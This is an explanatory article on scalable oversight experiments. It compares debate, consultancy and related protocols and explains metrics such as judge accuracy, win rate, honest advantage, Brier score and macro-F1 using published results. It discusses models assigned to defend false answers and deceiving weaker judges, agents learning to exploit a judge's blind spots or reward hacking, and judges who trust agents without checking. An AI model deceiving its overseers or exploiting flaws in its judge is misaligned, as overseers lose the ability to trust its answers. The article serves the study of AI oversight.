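# Metrics for scoring AI oversight protocols: judge accuracy, win rates and honest-agent advantage

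## What do oversight experiments set out to measure?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor. Developers train current language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This method depends on raters who can tell a true answer from a false one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that if they cannot, training yields models that merely sound truthful. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure through which a weaker judge, human or machine, supervises a stronger agent. It specifies who speaks, in what order, and what the judge sees before giving a verdict.

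*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, the best-known protocol. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh every fact about the two places, because the agents follow a single line of argument to a claim she can check herself.

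Irving and colleagues backed the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. If both agents play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to contest the answer, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone presents them. The experiments test whether people or language models get a comparable benefit from listening to a debate.

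### One question under four protocols

Most experiments use questions with two candidate answers, one true and one false. In an invented example, the question is why the pilot in a long science-fiction story turns back. Answer A is that she is short of fuel, and answer B, the true one, is that she recognised the voice on the radio. The agents have read the story, but the judge has not.

In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers, then picks one without hearing from any agent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) called this the naive judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also tested an "expert" judge, who reads the whole story, to see how well a judge does when nothing is hidden.

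In a one-sided argument protocol, the experimenter tells a single agent which answer to defend. The agent writes one argument, and the judge reads it and states a probability for each answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) named this protocol Propaganda in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They used it as a simplified model of RLHF, where a rater also scores an output without hearing any objections. They ran it twice on every question, once for each answer.

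In consultancy, the judge can question the consultant. If the consultant claims that the fuel was low, the judge can ask which passage mentions the gauge, and the consultant can reply with a quotation or a distraction. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the true answer to defend half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which an agent might learn to mislead its raters, for instance by flattering their opinions. Random assignment makes that dishonesty an explicit part of the experiment. It also gives the judge the same even odds as in a debate.

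In debate, a second agent defends the other answer. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge first writes down how likely each answer seems. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, first debater and second debater take turns speaking until the judge chooses to stop. Each speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotations, which the interface marks as genuine. A consultant gets twice the space, so the judge reads about as much per round under either protocol. Khan and colleagues used three rounds and kept the judge silent until the end. They also had a version called interactive debate, in which the judge may comment after each round.

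The order of speaking can matter too. With simultaneous turns, each debater sees only the arguments from earlier rounds. With sequential turns, the second speaker also sees the first speaker's latest argument, and in the last round can rebut it without facing a reply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference between the two formats. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still used simultaneous turns, because earlier work had found that judges tended to favour the second speaker. It also swapped the order in which the two arguments appeared.

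### Who picks the answer, and who faces whom

In the example, the experimenter assigned each agent an answer to defend. This gives a clean comparison between true and false answers, but it is unrealistic for an agent in training, which would produce its own answer and then justify it. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) suggested letting even an untrusted agent choose its side, provided that training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

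Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and added open debate, in which one agent, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers and its opponent defends the other. They reused conversations from their assigned-role runs, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The agent in these data therefore always "chooses" the answer it takes to be right, whereas training might teach an agent to choose the answer it expects the judge to accept.

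Later designs constrain the agents' roles even less. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer–critic debate, in which one agent writes and defends its own solution to a programming or logic problem and a critic may agree or disagree with it. The consultancy baseline removes the critic. This makes the comparison fairer, since the consultant isn't forced to argue for something it would reject. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has consultants work through their disagreements step by step instead of competing, and the judge checks the consensus they reach.

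Experimenters also choose each debater's opponent. In self-play, both debaters are copies of one model, so neither is more skilled. In cross-play, different models debate each other to measure which one persuades the judge more often. Khan and colleagues used cross-play to rank 20 debaters (four language models with various aids to persuasion) and self-play to measure how often the judge was right.

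### Building a gap between agent and judge

An experiment on oversight needs an agent that has an advantage over its judge, and the simplest way to create one is to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used stories averaging 27,700 characters, and one round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of a story. In 91% of debates, the judge started out nearly undecided, with opening probabilities between 45% and 55%.

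Giving agents a text that the judge can't see makes them superior only in a narrow sense, though. Elasky and colleagues observe that some of the judge's help may come from agents finding the right passage, which shows little about whether a judge can check reasoning that is in full view. Kenton and colleagues therefore added mathematics, logic and science questions on which the agent and judge see the same material and the judge is usually a weaker model. The agents kept one small privilege, a private space to reason before they spoke.

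The gap in ability between agent and judge varies widely. Elasky and colleagues measured it by having each model solve the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge Gemini 3 Flash 12.5%. On programming-contest problems, the agent Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge Qwen3.5-35B 65.2%. Both pairs count as a strong agent with a weak judge, but the second judge could solve most of the problems without help. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before human non-experts and a range of AI judges, and used public benchmark rankings to establish that the AI judges were weaker. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used tools to create a gap, giving some agents a calculator for school mathematics problems and the judge none.

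Experimenters studying oversight need questions with known answers so that they can assign one agent the correct answer to defend and another a wrong one, then check the judge's verdict. Sometimes they also have to create the wrong answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write wrong solutions plausible enough to mislead a weak judge.

Oversight protocols are meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, so a protocol that works on school mathematics may fail where the truth is harder to establish. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The dishonest model also defends the false answer because a prompt tells it to, and Kenton and colleagues note that their agents had been trained to be honest, which may make them poor liars. The honest side may therefore win partly because its opponent argues badly for the false answer.

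### Verdicts now, rewards later

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish two purposes that an oversight protocol can serve. It can help a judge catch a false statement or a bad action now, in which case the quality of the verdict matters most. Or it can supply the reward for training the agent, and then each verdict also changes what the agent will do later.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the second use. A generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the generator wins. If six votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before penalties for format and length. Training then makes whatever earned those votes more likely. The debate rewards did not depend on the problems' known answers, which the experimenters used only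 to track whether the generator was getting better at mathematics or just at pleasing the judge.

In this second use, the debate may eventually be dropped. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a trained agent can state its answer without an opponent or a judge, so any benefit has to come from habits it learned in training. The judge's errors also stop being equivalent. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong solution teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

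Khan et al. (2024) and Kenton et al. (2024) prompted existing models to debate and measured the outcome, without training agents on the judge's verdicts. Kenton et al. described this as a proxy, since in theory debate is expected to give accurate supervision only after training on the judge's signal is complete.

### What it means to reward honesty

A protocol rewards honesty on a given question if an agent seeking the judge's approval does better by defending the truth than by defending the falsehood. The agent need not value honesty for its own sake. The definition compares two runs with the same agent and judge. Suppose the judge has 80% confidence in the agent's answer when it is true and 60% when it is false. The agent is persuasive in both runs, but it does better by defending the truth. If the figures were 80% and 90%, an agent that cared only about approval would lie.

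Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hoped that, if this claim holds, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone). Kovařík and Carey (2019) formalized this hope in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They call the distance between the winning answer and the true one the debate error, and they call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play by both agents always brings that error to zero. In their toy model, each agent reveals one feature of the world per round. A debate of N rounds is truth-promoting for any question that depends on at most N features, because either agent can reveal every relevant feature on its own. If there are fewer rounds than relevant features, the debate is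 no longer guaranteed to be truth-promoting.

Researchers can observe only how particular models respond to particular prompts, not optimal play, so they have to infer the incentive from how those models fare on each side. Roger raised this difficulty in a comment on the Alignment Forum post of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asking whether arguing for the side it believes is really the best strategy for an AI trained to be as convincing as possible. He thought that answering this would probably require training the models.

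### Scoring a stated probability

A judge can give a verdict as a choice between A and B or as a probability, which carries more information. The log score, one of two common rules for scoring a probability, is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the true answer. Michael and colleagues used base 2, so a judge who gives the true answer 80% scores log₂ 0.8 ≈ −0.32, one who gives it 20% scores −2.32, and one who is certain of it scores 0.

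The rule encourages judges to report what they believe. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ −0.88, while reporting 90% lowers the expected score to about −1.10. Michael and colleagues also deducted 0.05 for every extra round, so that judges would stop once another round was unlikely to help much. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, whether that answer was true or false.

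The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. For the judge who gave the true answer 80%, summing over both answers gives (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. Some versions count only one answer and would give 0.04, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues sum over both answers and put a minus sign in front, so higher is better. They prefer this score to the log score for practical work because its worst possible value is −2. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of zero has a log score of minus infinity, which makes any average that includes it minus infinity too.

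Experimenters have built several competing metrics on these verdicts and scores. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict is the true answer. Win rate is the share of contests in which the judge picks the answer a given agent defends, whether or not it is true. An Elo rating combines an agent's win rates into a single measure of skill, and a 200-point lead predicts winning about 76% of contests. Honest advantage is how much better an agent scores when defending true answers than false ones. One version of it, the Agent Score Difference (ASD), is the judge's score for an agent defending the true answer minus the score for defending the false one. The Expected Agent Score (EAS) measures persuasive skill by averaging these two scores, weighted by how likely the agent is to argue for each answer. Khan and colleagues chose win rate and the overall Elo rating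 because both can be calculated without an answer key, unlike judge accuracy, honest advantage and ASD.

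## How is judge accuracy measured, and against which baseline?

Judge accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to state, but before calculating it an experimenter has to settle which agents the judge will hear. If a skilled debater faces a clumsy one, the judge may be right only because the skilled debater happened to defend the true answer. Khan and colleagues avoid this by measuring debate in self-play. With D for the agent, J for the judge and α for accuracy, their formula for debate is:

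α(D, J) = α(D, D, J)

The right-hand side is the share of correct verdicts when both debaters are copies of D, so a lasting advantage for one debater must come from the answer it defends. Language-model judges also tend to favour the debater in a particular position, so Khan and colleagues had them judge each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time.

For consultancy, the formula averages two runs:

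α(D, J) = ½ [α(D, –, J) + α(–, D, J)]

In consultancy, the judge questions a single consultant, with no opposing debater. The consultant defends the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other, and both runs count equally because the judge doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the true answer. Michael and colleagues found that judges questioning a GPT-4 consultant were right 74% of the time when it defended the true answer and 87% of the time when it defended the false one, an average of about 80%.

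Equivalently, if the judge sides with a truthful consultant a share h of the time and with a dishonest one a share d of the time, her accuracy is ½(h + 1 − d). If she always sides with the consultant, h = d = 1 and her accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

### The same debate result against different baselines

Khan et al. and Michael et al. both used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories, and hid the stories from the judges. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent.

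| Study, judges and agents | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: model judges, model agents | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, model agents | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human agents | not run | 74 | 84 | about 92.5 (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 agents | not run | 80 | 78 | about 92.5 (estimate) |

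How much debate appears to improve judge accuracy depends on the baseline. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 results, debate adds 28 points over direct answering for both model and human judges. It adds 22 points over consultancy for model judges, but only 10 for human judges. Model judges using debate still score about 17 points below a judge who reads the whole story, while human judges come close to matching that judge's accuracy.

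The direct-answering baseline shows what the judge already knew or could guess, including anything a model memorized in training. The human judges' 60% shows that people could sometimes pick the right answer from the wording alone. Consultancy gives the judge one informed agent, so comparing it with debate shows what the second agent adds. Comparison with a judge who reads the full text shows how much accuracy a judge loses by getting the evidence through agents.

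The human ceilings are estimates. Khan and colleagues took the 89% from the annotators who had tested the dataset. They expected the true ceiling to be higher because they had kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly. Michael and colleagues estimated 92.5% by asking their debaters after each session whether the official answer was right. The debaters called about 10% of the questions arguable and a few of the official answers wrong.

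Michael and colleagues' experiment also shows how much a baseline can change with the agent. Their 19 participants, most of them competitive debaters, took part in 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, and debate's 10-point accuracy advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human agents, debate accuracy fell by six points and consultancy accuracy rose by six, which erased the gap. Consultancy accuracy rose because GPT-4 was worse at deception. When defending a false answer, human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of sessions, and GPT-4 did so in only 13%. One weakness of the comparison is that the team introduced consultancy and the AI agents only partway through collecting the data, and the group of participants changed over those months.

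### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the comparison on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the agent, and four models of varying strength were the judges. When the experimenters assigned the roles, debate beat consultancy on every task, but it compared much less favourably with direct answering.

On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate, even for Gemma. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after a debate than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the fairest test, because Gemma was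 probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. On the ninth task, which combined images and text, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

Kenton and colleagues said that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over direct answering, and ideally accuracy as good as that of a judge with the article. They found neither. They attributed this to developers tuning models to answer questions directly, which makes judging a debate unfamiliar, and suggested training judges for it. The choice of wrong answers may also matter. They generally paired the true answer with a random wrong option, while the QuALITY experiments used the most tempting one. A random option is usually easier to rule out unaided, which leaves less room for debate to help.

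### Why assigned consultancy is easy to beat

Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. A real model would be a better adviser than that. When they let the consultant choose its side, it chose the true answer on 88% of the questions with hidden articles. A judge who always trusted the consultant would be right on 88% of those questions, compared with 50% when the consultant's side is assigned. The difference comes from the random assignment, not from using only one agent.

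Michael and colleagues intended assigned consultancy as a worst case, and an overseer can't assume that a model is usually honest on questions nobody can check. But even if debate beats that worst case, it may not improve on an ordinary AI adviser.

A judge's tendency to agree with the consultant can lower the baseline further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. It also notes that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If half of all consultants are right and the judge agrees with a share w of them all, where w is at least one half, her accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w, even if she agrees with every truthful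 one. At 72% agreement the limit is 78%, and at 90% it is 60%. In a debate, agreeing with one agent means rejecting the other, so the same tendency does no comparable harm. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from the judge's readiness to agree with consultants.

### Splitting the gain into its causes

Arnesen and colleagues first dealt with the judge's gullibility by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier QuALITY studies, so that its stated probabilities better matched how often it was right. They then compared four formats on 433 QuALITY questions, using versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that they had trained to persuade this judge. The accuracies below are averages over several stages of that training.

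| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer in a separate session; the experimenter averages the two verdicts | 72% |
| Double consultancy | The cases for both answers side by side, written by agents that never see each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | The cases for both answers side by side; each agent reads the other's opening before its second speech | 77% |

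Averaging two separate verdicts adds four points to judge accuracy. Suppose a judge gives answer A 80% after hearing the consultant for A, and gives answer B 70% after hearing the consultant for B. She believed both consultants, so one of her verdicts is right and the other is wrong. But her average probability for A is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, so the averaged verdict is A. Averaging cancels out her general tendency to agree with the consultant she hears, so the result depends on which case was stronger.

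Another three points come from showing the judge both cases at once, so she can compare them. Only the last two points separate double consultancy from debate, in which the agents can answer each other. Even those may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were as accurate in single-round debates, where neither agent can reply to the other, as in two-round debates.

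So at least seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides, without refutation, yet Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on refutation. An 8-billion-parameter model may be poor at exposing lies. However, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three with a much larger model, and in 2026 Elasky and colleagues saw no measurable change when they removed the rebuttals from debates between far stronger models.

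### A baseline without forced lying

Elasky and colleagues' proposer–critic design avoids the weak baseline because it never assigns anyone a false answer. The judge marks the proposed solution correct or incorrect. In the simplest version of consultancy, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed solution, much as an ordinary AI rater does in training. Full consultancy adds the agent's defence of its solution, and debate adds a critic. In this design, accuracy at answering directly measures only how hard the task is, because solving a problem is a different task from marking someone else's solution.

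Plain accuracy is misleading in this design. If Qwen3.5-122B proposed correct programming solutions at its solo rate of 73.7%, a judge who approved everything would be 73.7% accurate without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". For "incorrect", the F1 score combines the share of solutions marked "incorrect" that were incorrect with the share of incorrect solutions that the judge caught. The judge who approves everything gets an F1 of about 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so the macro-F1 is about 0.42.

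Against this fairer baseline, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of agent and judge, with no gain for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The result still refines Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding by showing that, with stronger models, debate can help even when the judge can see all the information, provided the critic is better than the judge at evaluating solutions.

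### Starting from what the judge already believes

Judges often have opinions on public questions before a debate begins, unlike the judges in the QuALITY experiments, who had no prior opinion about the stories. A judge who is right after a debate may therefore have been right before it, so some newer experiments ask for a verdict both before and after the protocol. The change in accuracy equals the share of judges who moved from wrong to right, minus the share who moved from right to wrong. Each judge's first verdict is the baseline, and the experimenter can count corrections and harmful reversals separately. However, a judge who has just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

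Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims from a fact-checked dataset in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, with GPT-4o as the agent. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

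The paper's abstract reports a 15.2-point improvement for judges with mainstream views, which is the difference between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points from a starting point of 64.2%. Nearly half of the reported improvement comes from consultancy, which lowered these judges' accuracy by 7.5 points. Among the sceptics, accuracy rose under both protocols, and debate's 4.7-point lead was not statistically significant.

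Consultancy's small overall change in accuracy also combines two large changes that nearly cancelled out, because the consultant was persuasive whether truthful or dishonest. When the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report are combined, accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% for judges with a truthful consultant and fell from about 61% to 37% for judges with a dishonest one.

Carro and colleagues used a similar design in October 2026, with 507 people across five experiments. The claims were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge saw only one debate or consultancy. About half the judges in each experiment started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change well within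 what chance could produce.

The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct, and it ended less than eight points above chance. The difference in final scores, 57.6% against 48.8%, is therefore less striking than the 16-point gain. In another experiment, Carro and colleagues tested people on a related claim that the debate had not covered. They conclude that the benefit carried over, but the 58.4% accuracy was not significantly above chance.

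Carro and colleagues got mixed results with language-model judges. They treat a model's verdict before the debate as equivalent to direct answering, and most of the models already did well on that measure. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the change was not quite significant, and it fell by a similar amount with consultancy. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. When the researchers instructed the models to hold particular beliefs, often false ones, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three commercial models.

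Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. This fits the large gains on hidden stories. They also think their results may repeat a pattern Kenton and colleagues found, in which debate does little for judges far weaker than the agent or nearly its equal. They call this reading tentative because they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

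### When the better protocol depends on the judge

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) shows another way a baseline can mislead. The study used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The weaker judges answered 19.6% correctly when working alone and 49.2% after a debate, a gain of about 30 points. A judge picking at random between the two models' answers would be right half the time, so on average debate helped no more than a list of the two candidate answers would have.

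Double consultancy did better, at 57.0%. In disagreement resolution, where the models may change their answers, judges reached 62.1%. They would have reached 64.6% by always accepting the answer of the model that was stronger on the benchmark, though an overseer without an answer key may not know which model that is.

These averages hide a difference between weak and strong judges. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the agents, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by about 3 points for stronger ones. The paper's explanation is that strong judges can extract useful information from the agents' disagreement, while weak judges do better when the agents have already settled it.

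The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agents' consensus in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy mostly measures how often the agents agreed on the truth. The experiment also assumed that the agents would follow their instructions and reason in good faith, so unlike assigned consultancy, it didn't test what happens when an agent argues for a falsehood.

### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy counts a hesitant correct verdict the same as a certain one. A judge is well calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy, so she is right on about 80% of the verdicts she gives with 80% confidence. Michael and colleagues grouped verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across the groups. The gap was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also found better calibration in debate, where the Brier score was 0.231, compared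 with 0.335 in consultancy (lower is better).

Judges who are usually right can still score poorly if they make confident mistakes or take many rounds. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule combines the log score with a small penalty for each extra round, and a judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Although 74% of their verdicts in consultancies were right, they scored worse on average than if they had answered 50% immediately.

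If a judge is right more often when more confident, an overseer can raise accuracy by keeping only the confident verdicts. Khan and colleagues' human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of debates, and they were right in 94% of those. In Carro and colleagues' data, requiring 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Filtering by confidence helped less in Michael and colleagues' human debates, where judges were right 88% of the time when at least 95% confident, compared with 84% overall.

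## Why can a judge be accurate while the protocol fails to reward honesty?

A judge can reach high accuracy without checking anything if the agent usually tells the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust. The agent can pick either answer, and the judge always believes it, giving that answer a probability of 1 and the other 0. If the agent picks the true answer on 90% of questions, the judge is also right on 90% of questions.

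On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge, which always accepts the agent's answer, could therefore be more accurate than a weak judge who tried to weigh the arguments. But OpenTrust provides no oversight, because an agent that lied on every question would earn the same full score while the judge's accuracy fell to zero.

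In *Open consultancy*, Roger describes how this could happen during training. A judge trained alongside a consultant that chooses its own side could learn to trust the consultant completely. The consultant would then get the maximum reward every time, so further training couldn't change its behaviour. Roger proposes that the judge score each argument as if the experimenter had assigned the side. This ignores useful evidence, because a good agent's choice is a strong sign of which answer is true, but it makes the reward depend on the argument.

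Even then, the protocol rewards honesty only if the truth is easier to argue convincingly than the falsehood. A commenter on the post doubted that this holds when the judge is not an expert. The commenter could write one plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whichever it was. In a debate, she would see both and have to choose between them.

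### Judges who follow the agent either way

The open-role experiments that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2024 came close to OpenTrust in practice. Their agent chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, the judges found the agent about equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. Their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong.

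A judge like this raises her accuracy by trusting the agent more. Suppose she accepts the same share w of the agent's true and false answers, and a share c of all its answers are true. Her accuracy is then cw + (1 − c)(1 − w). If c is 88%, her accuracy rises from about 73% when she accepts 80% of answers to 88% when she accepts them all, but she remains as likely to accept a false answer as a true one.

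Judges sided with the agent less often in open debate than in open consultancy, or equally often. They were much more accurate in debate when the agent was wrong, and somewhat less accurate when it was right. Overall, they were still more accurate in open consultancy on the hidden-article tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, and weaker judges were more accurate in consultancy.

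The agent's accuracy helps explain why catching errors through debate raises judge accuracy so little. If the agent is right on 88% of questions, each extra percentage point of right answers that the judge rejects lowers her accuracy by 0.88 points, while each extra point of wrong answers she rejects raises it by only 0.12. To keep accuracy unchanged, debate would have to increase the rejection of wrong answers by more than seven points for each point by which it increased the rejection of right ones. The ratio is lower when the agent is less accurate, at about five to one for an agent that is right on 84% of questions and two and a half to one for one that is right on 71%.

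Judges probably had trouble with wrong answers partly because the questions were harder. They did worse when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions consultants get wrong are harder than average, whereas the experimenters assigned answers at random, regardless of difficulty. Comparing right and wrong choices therefore also compares easier and harder questions.

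In the Alignment Forum discussion of the work by Kenton and colleagues, Roger and the experimenters disagreed about what to measure. Roger said he wasn't surprised that open consultancy did poorly when the consultant was mistaken. He saw open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, and would take the trained consultant's choice as the final answer. The experimenters replied that they scored the judge's verdict because that is the feedback the consultant would receive in training. Roger's comments also prompted them to look for bugs and correct their results.

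### False approvals and false rejections

In training, the agent is rewarded when the judge approves its answer, so its incentive to be right depends on how much more often she approves right answers than wrong ones. False approvals and false rejections both shrink that difference. If the judge approves 89% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, being right raises the agent's chance of a reward by 49 percentage points. If she approves every answer, being right doesn't raise its chance at all.

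Suppose an agent proposes answers to 100 questions and gets 90 right. The table compares a judge who approves everything with one who checks the answers but makes mistakes.

| | Approves everything | Checks imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0 | 0.46 |
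| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The F1 score for a label is 2H / (2H + A + M), where H is the number of times the judge applies the label rightly, A is the number of times she applies it wrongly, and M is the number of cases she misses. For the second judge and the label "incorrect", H is 6, A is 10 and M is 4, so F1 is 12/26, or 0.46. Macro-F1 averages the two labels' scores, so the ten wrong answers count as much as the ninety right ones. The checking judge therefore has a clearly higher macro-F1 despite her lower accuracy.

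Macro-F1 depends on how often the agent is right, so it still doesn't directly measure the agent's incentive to be right. If only half the answers were right and the second judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, her macro-F1 would rise from 0.69 to 0.74, but the agent's gain from being right would not change.

A one-point rise in either error rate reduces that gain equally, so the reason to worry more about false approvals is their effect as training continues. An agent that discovers a flaw the judge misses can repeat it and collect the reward each time. After a false rejection, the agent may still find another correct answer that the judge accepts. But false rejections could do more harm if they follow a pattern. For example, a judge who rejects every unfamiliar method would train the agent to avoid such methods.

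### When a critic reduced false approvals

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published proposer–critic experiments that show how much of debate's gain came from fewer false approvals. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming-contest problems or 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The table shows how results changed from open consultancy to debate, with both kinds of error as percentages of all questions.

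| Agent and judge | Task | Macro-F1 change, points | False approvals | False rejections | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 80.5 → 87.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 80.8 → 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 69.7 → 80.7 |
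| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 81.9 → 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 76.4 → 77.6 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, false approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. False rejections didn't rise in any pair, so this form of debate avoided the increase that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024. One likely reason is that the opponent in their study had to object even when the agent was right, while this critic could agree. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

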